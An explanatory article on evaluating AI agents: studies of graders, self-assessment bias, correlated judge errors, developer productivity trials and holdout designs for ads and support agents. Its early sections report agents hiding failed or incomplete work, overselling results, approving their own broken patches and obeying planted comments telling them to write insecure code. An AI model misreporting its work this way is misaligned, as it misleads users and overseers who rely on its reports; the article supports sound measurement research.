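The evidence doesn't show a clear improvement, and no study here gave the same tasks to several generations of models. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained specifically to deceive users less, always told the user when the document didn't exist. But when it had no tool for downloading the document, it hid the failure in 73% of runs, about the same as the average model.

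Smyth and colleagues tested newer models and found that all of them usually concealed incomplete work. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. It was 94% across the three GPT-5.6 models, even though OpenAI had already rewarded an earlier model for admitting that a task was impossible. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about what they had left undone. The researchers had adjusted the tasks until the tasks reliably produced this behaviour, so these rates are likely to be higher than in everyday use.

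Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models, but that finding concerns instructions to say false things, not misreporting of the model's own work.

A more capable model can produce fewer false successes even if it misreports a larger share of its failures, because it fails less often. If an agent fails 20% of its tasks and misreports half of those failures, 10% of its runs are false successes. If its successor fails 5% and misreports 80% of those failures, the rate falls to 4%. That advantage can disappear if people respond by giving the new model harder work. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a first-hand account from Redwood Research of agents overselling their work, describes frequent use of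 agents on tasks that are very difficult or hard to check, and suggests that this makes the problem more common and more visible.

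## Can a model be trusted to grade its own work or another model's?

A developer asks a coding agent to show order times in each customer's time zone. The agent takes this to mean the time zone of the billing address, and writes both the code and its test on that basis. The test passes, but a customer from Chicago who is travelling in Tokyo sees the wrong time. Companies often have a language model decide whether work like this succeeded.

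If the agent grades itself in the same conversation, that conversation still contains its misreading and the test that seemed to confirm it. A fresh copy of the same model gets only the request and the code, so it might catch the problem. But it has the same gaps in knowledge and will tend to interpret an ambiguous request the same way. A model from another company was trained differently, though probably on much of the same text, so it may share some of these errors too. None of these graders can check what the traveller sees unless it has access to the screen.

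### Grading in the same conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rate work more leniently when it appears to be their own. They kept the work the same and changed where it appeared. In the neutral version, a patch (a proposed change to a program) appeared in the user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the other versions, the patch appeared in the model's own reply, either together with the rating or before the user asked for one. The study tested ten models, which usually gave scores out of ten for correctness or risk.

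With the neutral version, GPT-5 was very good at telling its own working patches from its broken ones, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier reply and to 0.89 when the patch and the rating were in the same reply, mostly because GPT-5 rated broken patches higher.

Safety ratings also shifted when models appeared to be judging their own work. The researchers planted comments in some programs telling the model to write insecure code, and kept the patches where it had obeyed. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared to be their own. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 when the leak was presented neutrally, but 0 when it was presented as the model's own action. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

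Khullar and colleagues conclude that the bias is strongest when the work and the rating come in the same reply. The correctness results fit this, but approvals of insecure patches rose most when the patch was in an earlier reply. The cause is uncertain. Part of it may be that models learn to write coherent replies, and a low score straight after a confident patch would contradict what the model has just written. Coherence can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the researchers put GPT-5's patches into its side of the conversation. The model seems to respond to something in its own work. Telling it who wrote the patch made little difference, typically less than half a point.

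This makes self-graders easy to overrate. To test one, a company needs patches that are known to work or fail, and it is convenient to use a fixed set written by people or other models. Claude Sonnet 4 would look nearly perfect on such a test, rating the working patch higher in 99 of 100 pairs. GPT-5 did so in only 89 of 100 pairs when it rated its own patches in the same reply in which it wrote them.

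The company could also set the wrong pass mark. Suppose other models' broken patches score 4 on average and their working patches score 8, so the company accepts anything that scores 6 or more. If the grading model gives its own broken patches two extra points, a typical one passes. To avoid this, the company would have to test the grader on patches the grader had just written, in the same format it will use at work.

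### A fresh copy of the same model

The neutral version in that study was in effect a fresh copy of the model, and it did very well. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on harder tasks. Agents attempted 100 programming problems, and a fresh copy of the same model then estimated how likely each patch was to be correct. The copy could read the code but not run it.

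| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The difference between that and 0.99 probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models. A typical problem here needed about 107 lines of changes across four files, and a patch can look sensible while missing something in a file the reviewer never opens. A fresh start removes the pressure to agree with earlier work, but it doesn't help the model find a flaw it can't recognize.

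For all three models, another copy of the model that saw only the problem, before any code was written, predicted the results slightly better than the reviewers did. With 100 problems, the differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible patch reassures the reviewer.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates by up to 15 points and raised the cost from 23 to 52 cents per patch. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, so the reviewer was less overconfident but no better at telling them apart. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad patches, though this difference could be due to chance.

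*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews done in a fresh conversation with reviews done in the original one, using 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors. Fresh reviewers found 27% of the errors, and reviewers in the original conversation found 28%. A second review in the original conversation did worse than a fresh one. The study is small, and because Song planted the errors, the model wasn't judging its own mistakes.

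### Do models favor their own work?

In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could recognize its own writing, and that models better at this favored their own writing more strongly. They called this favoring self-preference. It differs from self-attribution bias, in which a model's rating of the same work changes with the work's place in the conversation.

A judge can pick its own wrong answer for a duller reason, which is that the question is hard and it doesn't know which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions the judge had got wrong and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer:

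**self-preference = how often the judge picks its own wrong answer − how often it picks another model's wrong answer**

On a set of exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 62% of the time. It also picked other models' wrong answers 43% of the time, so self-preference can explain at most 19 percentage points. When Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this comparison as a control, only 10.4% of the measured bias remained. On the news summaries Panickssery and colleagues used, the effect reversed.

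Some self-preference seems to be real. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, which a computer could check. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say wrongly that it passed if GPT-5 had written the code than if an unrelated model had. For nine of the other eleven judges, that ratio was between 0.8 and 1.8. These mistakes were rare, since GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall. GPT-5's own bugs may also be harder to spot than a weaker model's, but Pombal and colleagues say that self-preference persisted after they controlled for difficulty.

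Telling a judge who did the work can also bias its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ingredients, such as characters and events, on a seven-point scale. Without labels, they found no general self-preference after adjusting for the quality of each set and the strictness of each judge. The same sets scored about 4.9 when the label read "your own selection" and 4.5 when it named "another language model", regardless of who had chosen them. Khullar and colleagues saw almost no such effect with code, perhaps because a patch can be wrong in a way that a list of story ingredients can't. A company can easily avoid the problem by not telling the judge who did the work.

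### A different model

Using another company's model as the judge should deal with self-preference, but it helps less with shared mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, two judges with an 8% error rate would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases. These judges were both wrong in about 5% of cases, 7.7 times as often as that kind of calculation predicts. So when one judge is wrong, another will make the same mistake about 60% of the time.

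A judge model that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent will presumably miss many of the agent's errors. This problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models and for models from the same developer.

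Adding more judges helps less than the count suggests. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

**effective judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)**

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

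A panel can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label shopping data, a panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones but still beat every individual judge on it. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using judges from different companies did help. But among the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies were about as closely correlated as three of Google's Gemini models.

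### What the grader can see

A grader may also fail because it hasn't been given the evidence. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested this with an agent that edited a website to get more people to sign up. After each of six rounds, a grader decided whether to keep or undo the agent's change.

The measure of real progress was the number of sign-ups from simulated visitors, which a program calculated from page size, the amount of text, the number of steps and whether there was a clear sign-up button. The agent couldn't access the program, so it couldn't raise the count by describing its work well.

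Park and Choi used the same agent each time and changed only the grader. In the first version, the agent graded its own work. In the second, a stronger model graded it after reading the complete files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, with a warning that decorative additions can drive visitors away. In the third, the grade was based on the number of sign-ups. The site started with about 33 sign-ups, and they ran each version three times.

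| Grader | Accepted changes that did not help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| The sign-up count | 0%, by definition | 113 | 113 |

In all 54 rounds, the agent said its change was an improvement. In one of the self-graded runs, it raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three rounds by removing steps and adding a clear button. It then added customer quotes and other standard marketing touches, and approved each one, but sign-ups had fallen to 91 by the end.

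The stronger model was more critical, but it accepted 40% of the changes that didn't help and rejected 38% of those that did. It approved one new page header because the header seemed to make signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23. Although the model's reasoning was sensible, it couldn't have learned from the files how these visitors would react.

Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task where it could see all the criteria for success, such as an email field and exactly three steps, and it made no mistakes. The agent's own verdicts were still poor, and half of the changes it accepted achieved nothing.

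In another version of the sign-up task, the agent learned only whether its change had been accepted, not the number of sign-ups. It averaged 110 sign-ups, close to the 113 with full feedback. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from undoing bad changes, not from seeing the count.

This is a small pilot with an artificial measure. Park and Choi chose how each feature affected sign-ups, and other choices would have changed the size of the gap. The simulator also rewarded the agent for removing email verification. The stronger model had rejected that change because it would let in unverified accounts, and a real business might well do the same.

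The simulated visitors were also the same in every round, so any change in sign-ups came from the website. On a real site, sign-ups might rise because of a holiday or a new ad. A grader with access to the real count can catch false claims of success, but it can still give the agent credit for sign-ups that would have happened anyway.

### The case for model judges

Model judges are cheap, and they can assess work that no program can check, such as whether a page is well designed. Developers can also tune them. An engineer at Anthropic found that agents praised their own mediocre work, and that a separate evaluator was also lenient but much easier to make stricter than the agents themselves. At first the evaluator would find a real problem, then reason its way to approving the work anyway. The engineer gave it examples with detailed scores, read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong, and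 rewrote its instructions over several rounds.

This evaluator could also open the finished program in a browser and click through it. An agent working alone on a game maker produced a game that didn't respond to the controls. The system with the evaluator produced one that worked, but that system also had a separate planning agent and cost more than 20 times as much. The evaluator's standard was one engineer's taste, so the result doesn't show how well its judgments would match other people's.

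A company can measure a judge's errors by having people grade a random sample of the same work, and then correct for them. Let *q* be the share of all work the judge passes, *t* the share of good work it passes, and *f* the share of bad work it passes. Then

**share of work that is good = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)**

Suppose the sample shows that the judge passes 95% of good work and 40% of bad work. If it passes 73% of all the work, the share that is really good is (0.73 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40) = 60%.

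Rescaling a model's estimates corrects the total but doesn't identify which pieces are bad. Kaddour and colleagues could rescale GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to match its actual success rate almost perfectly, but the patches would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would still be 0.58.

The correction also goes out of date if the agent learns what the judge tends to pass. Suppose the share of good work stays at 60%, but the agent's bad work becomes more persuasive and the judge now passes 60% of it. The judge then passes 81% of all the work, and the old correction turns this into an estimate that 75% is good. The company sees a 15-point improvement that didn't happen, much like the shop owner who kept dividing by 6.5. Whenever the agent changes, the company needs new human grades of that agent's own work.

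Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of human grades needed by more than half. A company that would need 1,000 human grades to measure an agent's success rate precisely enough would still need at least 500 with such a judge.

The people whose ratings are used to calibrate the judge also need information that the judge lacks. If they read the same support conversation and guess whether the customer's router now works, the company will calibrate the judge to their guesses. Someone would have to call the customer or test the connection to find out.

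## Do the reported gains from AI agents hold up against a control group?

A good grader can confirm that a coding agent's program works, but it can't show how long the developer would have taken to write it without the agent, which is needed to calculate the incremental effect. Researchers have tried to measure that time for AI coding tools, and the best-known attempt dates from early 2025, when the tools were much weaker.

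### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The attempt came from METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 jobs, the equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. The effect is

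***S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1**

For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut the time to 76 minutes, and after the study they believed it had cut it to 80. The measured time with AI was 119 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting 61 and 62 minutes respectively.

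The developers seem to have overestimated how long jobs would have taken without AI, which they had to guess. Timing errors don't explain their mistake, because they themselves reported how long each job took, and comparing those times with a comparison group's showed the mistake.

Becker and colleagues had the developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so the assignment couldn't affect the size of the task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without anybody getting more done, for example by writing wordier code.

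The 19% slowdown is now out of date. Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. They were also working on code they knew extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later models might speed up the same people on the same projects. The gap of 39 percentage points between the effect the developers believed AI had on their speed and the measured effect remains more relevant.

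### A control group that began to disappear

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 jobs. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
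| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained about posts that presented the result as an 18% productivity boost, when METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any gain.

METR thinks the true time savings are larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One admitted to avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

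A few such jobs can make a large difference. Suppose a developer has nine ordinary jobs that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. On all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 19.1, a saving of about 50%. If she submits only the nine ordinary jobs, a perfectly run experiment finds a saving of 5%. The coin flip makes the two groups of submitted jobs alike, but the experiment can't measure the saving on a job she never submitted.

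This had already begun in the first study. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant describes holding back jobs that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, so the 19% slowdown may also be somewhat overstated.

The second experiment had other problems. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish a job if the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those jobs. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining jobs would make working without AI look faster than it was. Others ran several agents at once and did something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long any one job had taken.

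METR's argument relies partly on developers knowing which jobs AI would speed up, and the first study gives some reason to doubt their judgment. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, checked this in the published data. AI cut the time taken by about 12% on jobs where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This suggests the developers had some idea where AI would help. With deliberately generous assumptions about the missing jobs and people, TFD got an overall saving of about 20%, compared with 6% in the unadjusted data. This rough calculation has no margins of error, and TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying others. AI was probably saving these developers time by late 2025, but the experiment can't show how much.

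### From lines of code to finished software

Employers rarely assign AI tools to developers at random. They usually count what their developers produce, and that count reflects everything else that changed as well as the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of merged, or accepted, pull requests per engineer, and reached its target in the tenth month.

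He and colleagues had records for 802 developers, and they did have a comparison group, though not a random one. Developers chose when to start using AI. The early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they touched the tools, by nearly two standard deviations, so comparing users with non-users would have credited AI with a difference that was there all along. The researchers instead compared each developer with his or her own earlier output, then removed the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same:

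**effect of AI = growth in adopters' output ÷ growth in the comparison group's output**

If an adopter's output doubles while the comparison group's rises by a third, the estimated effect is a 1.5-fold increase (2 ÷ 1.33). The comparison group included 113 developers who never adopted the tools.

By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing as they used it more, reaching twice its original level after about nine months of use. With strict controls for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the company's actual level of AI use multiplied output by an estimated 1.5. AI therefore probably explains much of the company's doubling, but perhaps not all of it. A developer who takes up AI at the start of a busy project would produce more in the following months even without it. This is the activity bias that misled analysts of display ads, and the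 method can't fully remove it.

The company had also told its engineers which number it would be watching. The added pull requests were larger than before and contained more new features and bug fixes, which suggests that engineers weren't just splitting the same work into more pieces, the easiest way to raise that number. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Reviewers each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of the changes than human review did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, although it only includes mistakes that somebody noticed.

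A merged pull request may still be a long way from software that anyone uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through each stage of the work. The table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, or agents that work alone.

| What they counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple of the output expected without AI |
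|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The same tools can therefore appear to raise output seventeenfold or by 30%, and both figures could be correct. Similarly, Facebook's randomized experiments found much larger lifts for page views than for purchases.

The control group here was again not random. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were using AI privately. They matched on the previous 12 weeks of activity and required the earlier developer to be similarly active on the starting date, which reduces activity bias. They estimate that autocomplete increased commits by 36%, while field experiments had found a productivity gain of roughly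 26%. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is small compared with the errors in the Facebook studies.

Why does so much of the gain disappear along the way? Demirer and colleagues argue that people still have to review, combine and release what the AI writes, and that more code is a poor substitute for their time. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

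**(*θ* × *A*⁻³ + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)**

Here *θ* measures how much the next stage depends on the previous stage's output, and the exponents follow from the paper's estimate of how easily code can replace human effort. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. The model fits the pattern in the table, but it leaves out that people would move some of their time from writing code to reviewing it.

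Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any. This part of the study has no control group. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The marketplace data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which few people outside the company would download.

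### What OpenAI's success rates can show

The amount of text an agent produces is an even less direct measure of success than lines of code. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens (small pieces of AI-written text) in June 2026 as in November 2025. The company has also measured how often its agents complete the jobs researchers give them, which is more useful.

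OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains the method. Another AI agent, the classifier, judges whether each job succeeded, and OpenAI groups the jobs by how long a person would need for them. The published rates leave out jobs whose outcome the classifier found uncertain. For example, if the classifier judged that agents completed 37 jobs out of 100 and failed at 43, and was uncertain about the other 20, the success rate would be 37 ÷ 80, or 46%. The rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 37% to 57%, depending on the uncertain cases. The classifier may also miss some of the same errors the agents miss, as model judges often do.

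OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which used an updated method. The new figures count only jobs that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
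| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is good evidence that agents now finish more of the work that OpenAI's researchers give them. How much faster it makes the researchers depends on things that a success rate doesn't include. Suppose a job takes a person *T* hours, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and writing the request and checking the result takes *c* hours. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole job by hand. On average,

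**time with the agent = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *T***

For a job that takes three hours without the agent, with half an hour of checking when the agent is used, raising the agent's success rate from 23% to 46% cuts the researcher's average time from 2.8 hours to 2.1, so the saving grows from 6% to 29%. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average at 46% is 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the job without the agent. The agent saves time only when its success rate, *p*, is greater than *c* ÷ *T*, the checking time divided by the time the job takes without the agent.

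The formula underestimates the agent's benefit when a failed attempt contains something useful, which is often the case, and overestimates it when the researcher fails to recognize a failure. It also leaves out jobs that nobody would have done by hand. An agent that runs an extra experiment overnight saves no time, but the experiment may still be worth having.

The rise from 23% to 46% may also partly reflect a change in what researchers delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running finished models. With equal numbers of both jobs, the combined rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the jobs were monitoring, it would be about 66%, with no change in the agents. The mix could equally have shifted toward harder jobs. OpenAI's September report says researchers delegated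 higher-level and longer work as the year went on, and if the jobs within each time band also got harder, the figures understate how much the agents improved.

An unaided success rate is also easy to misread. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* summarizes Udinmwen (2026) and turns the 25% unaided success rate into a 75% failure rate, but the other 75% can include jobs that an agent finished with help. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful jobs in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one human intervention.

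OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents. In a survey of 101 people described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to them. METR's first study is a reason not to treat this strong preference as a measure of how much the agents speed up work. OpenAI doesn't treat its own measures that way either. It expects research as a whole to accelerate less than these figures suggest, and notes that while its researchers are running more experiments each, they also have much more computing power than in 2025.

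METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside measurement of a lab's speed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the historical rate without AI assistance.

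METR had no version of Anthropic without AI to use as a control, so its estimate compares the company with its own past. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power, the most obvious alternative explanation, doesn't account for the change. Outsiders can't check the rest of the reasoning very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Support agents that charge by the resolution

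In customer service, the supplier's count can determine the bill. Intercom, for example, charges $0.99 for a conversation in which the customer stopped replying. The counting rules at Intercom, Zendesk and Atlassian apply only to conversations the agent has had, so they include no estimate of what the customers would have done without the agent.

A client can't get that estimate by comparing the agent with human staff, because the staff receive the conversations that the agent couldn't handle. These questions are harder, so the staff take longer and solve fewer of them, and would look worse than the agent even if they were better at every kind of question. This selection effect grows as the agent takes over more of the easy questions.

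No vendor seems to have published a randomized test of how many of its billed resolutions the agent caused. The evidence is better for AI that assists human support workers, including research cited by He and colleagues in which the less experienced workers gained most. But a client can't use this evidence to work out what an agent working alone has added.

The following invented figures show what a test could reveal. A company sends 1,000 customers to the agent and 1,000 others, chosen at random, to its old help page. Both groups can still reach the staff. The agent reports 600 resolutions, and the company pays $594. Over the next week, 520 customers in the agent's group need help from the staff, compared with 700 in the other group. If everyone who managed without the staff is among the agent's 600 resolutions, they break down like this:

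**600 billed = 120 who needed the staff after all + 300 who would have managed with the help page + 180 whom the agent helped**

The company was invoiced $0.99 per conversation but has paid $3.30 for each one that the agent saved its staff. If a conversation with the staff costs $8, the agent has saved $1,440 for $594. If it costs $3, the agent has saved $540 and the company has lost money, even though the invoice price is about a third of the staff cost.

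## Which holdout designs can show what an agent added?

The hypothetical support test works because the customers were divided at random before the agent dealt with any of them. In every holdout, someone or something other than the agent must assign the groups before the agent chooses whom to act on. A ten-line program can do this, as long as the agent can't influence it.

An agent can bias the comparison without trying to cheat. Suppose a company tells its sales agent to contact 1,000 customers and leave another 1,000 alone for comparison. The agent leaves people with no phone number on file out of the first group, because it can't call them, but such people remain in the second. If they also tend to buy less, the agent will look more effective than it is.

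### When an algorithm chooses who sees each ad

Random assignment isn't enough if an algorithm then picks people from each group and the analyst compares only those people. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, found this problem in a Facebook test they ran with the City of Detroit, which was recruiting staff. Facebook randomly chose which of 14 ads each person could see, but its algorithm decided who actually saw one. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the ads for a domestic violence officer, which pictured mostly women, and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for a patrol officer, which had a man in the foreground.

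That gap is small, but with about 96,000 people it is too large to be due to chance. Gender is one of the few characteristics Facebook reports to advertisers. The algorithm uses many others, and the audiences may have differed more on those.

Braun and Schwartz show that this can make the better ad look worse. They imagine an audience of poets and "quants" (people who like numbers), and two ads, one built on words and one on numbers. The table shows effects as extra responses per 1,000 people who see the ad.

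| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on poets | 12 | 8 |
| Effect on quants | 31 | 29 |
| Quants among the people who saw it | 42% | 74% |
| Average effect | 20 | 24 |

The words ad works better on both poets and quants. But quants respond more to any ad, and the algorithm shows them the numbers ad more often, so the numbers ad has the higher average. If quants had made up 57% of both audiences, the words ad would have averaged 23 and the numbers ad 20. An advertiser can't correct for this, because the platform doesn't report who is a poet and who is a quant.

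Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, reply that the problem affects only some of Meta's tests. Four of the five authors work for Meta at least part-time, but they had far more data than outsiders can get. In 3,204 Lift tests, which compare an ad with no ad, they checked 86 characteristics and found that the test and control groups differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation in only 0.16% of comparisons. In 181,890 A/B tests, which compare one ad with another, the people who saw each ad differed by that much in 22% of comparisons.

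Burtch and colleagues say this imbalance is intentional, because an advertiser wants to know how each campaign would do in normal use, when the algorithm chooses the audience. Braun and Schwartz don't really disagree. In the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), they say they object to presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments, not to the tests themselves.

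The same distinction applies to a company choosing between two sales agents. If it gives each agent a random half of its customers and compares total sales in the two halves, the result fairly includes each agent's skill at choosing whom to contact. If it instead compares sales per customer contacted, an agent with a worse sales pitch can win by picking the likeliest buyers. The company also needs a holdout to learn whether either agent is better than no agent.

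### Holding out individual customers

The simplest design is to hold out individual customers at random and analyse everyone in their assigned group, whether or not the agent contacted them. Advertisers have long done this with customer lists. Suppose a company randomly assigns 10,000 customers to its sales agent and 10,000 to a holdout, and the agent contacts 1,000 of its customers. Over the next month, 540 people in the agent's group buy something, compared with 500 in the holdout, so the agent caused about 40 sales, or four for every 100 customers it contacted.

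Counting only the 1,000 customers the agent contacted would overstate its effect. If 120 of them bought something, their purchase rate was 12%, compared with 5% in the holdout. The difference is seven points instead of four, and the extra three points are a selection effect.

Counting all 10,000 customers avoids that error but adds noise. The 9,000 the agent never contacted provide no information about its effect, and their purchases still vary by chance. In this example the standard error is about 31 sales, so if the agent had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap of 40 or more sales in either direction about one time in five.

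The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more selective. If the agent contacts a tenth of customers, the test requires roughly ten times as many customers as it would if the company could tell which people in the holdout the agent would have contacted. In online advertising, the share of people reached can be 3% or less. Advertisers have tried two ways of identifying the people in the holdout who would have been reached.

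### Placebo messages

One design is to show the holdout a different ad, usually for a charity. The analyst then compares people who saw the real ad with people who saw the charity ad, and ignores everyone who saw neither. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) cites an experiment in which this made the estimate 31% more precise, equivalent to slightly more than doubling the sample.

The charity's ads cost money, which discourages advertisers from running large control groups. A more serious problem is that modern ad systems choose an audience for each ad. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a maker of expensive women's shoes uses ads for a sea turtle rescue group as its placebo. The system learns to show the shoe ads to people who like fashion and the turtle ads to people who like nature. The fashion lovers would have bought more shoes anyway, so the shoe ads get credit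 for those sales. In Detroit, even the two placebo ads reached different audiences. Women made up 57.0% of the people who saw one and 50.8% of those who saw the other.

An agent could send a placebo too, such as a thank-you note with no offer in it. This would work if the agent chose the recipients first and a separate program then randomly assigned each one the offer or the note. If the agent knew the assignments in advance, it might choose different people for each message, which would make the comparison invalid. The note might also remind some customers to buy, which would make the test understate the agent's effect. A placebo makes little sense for a support agent, since a customer with a broken router needs an answer.

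### Logging what the agent would have done

Johnson and colleagues found a cheaper method, called ghost ads. When someone in the control group loads a page, the ad system checks whether the shoe ad would have won the auction. If so, it logs a "ghost" impression and shows whichever ad wins without the shoe company in the auction, so the shoe company pays nothing. The analyst can compare the people who saw the shoe ad with the people in the control group who would have seen it.

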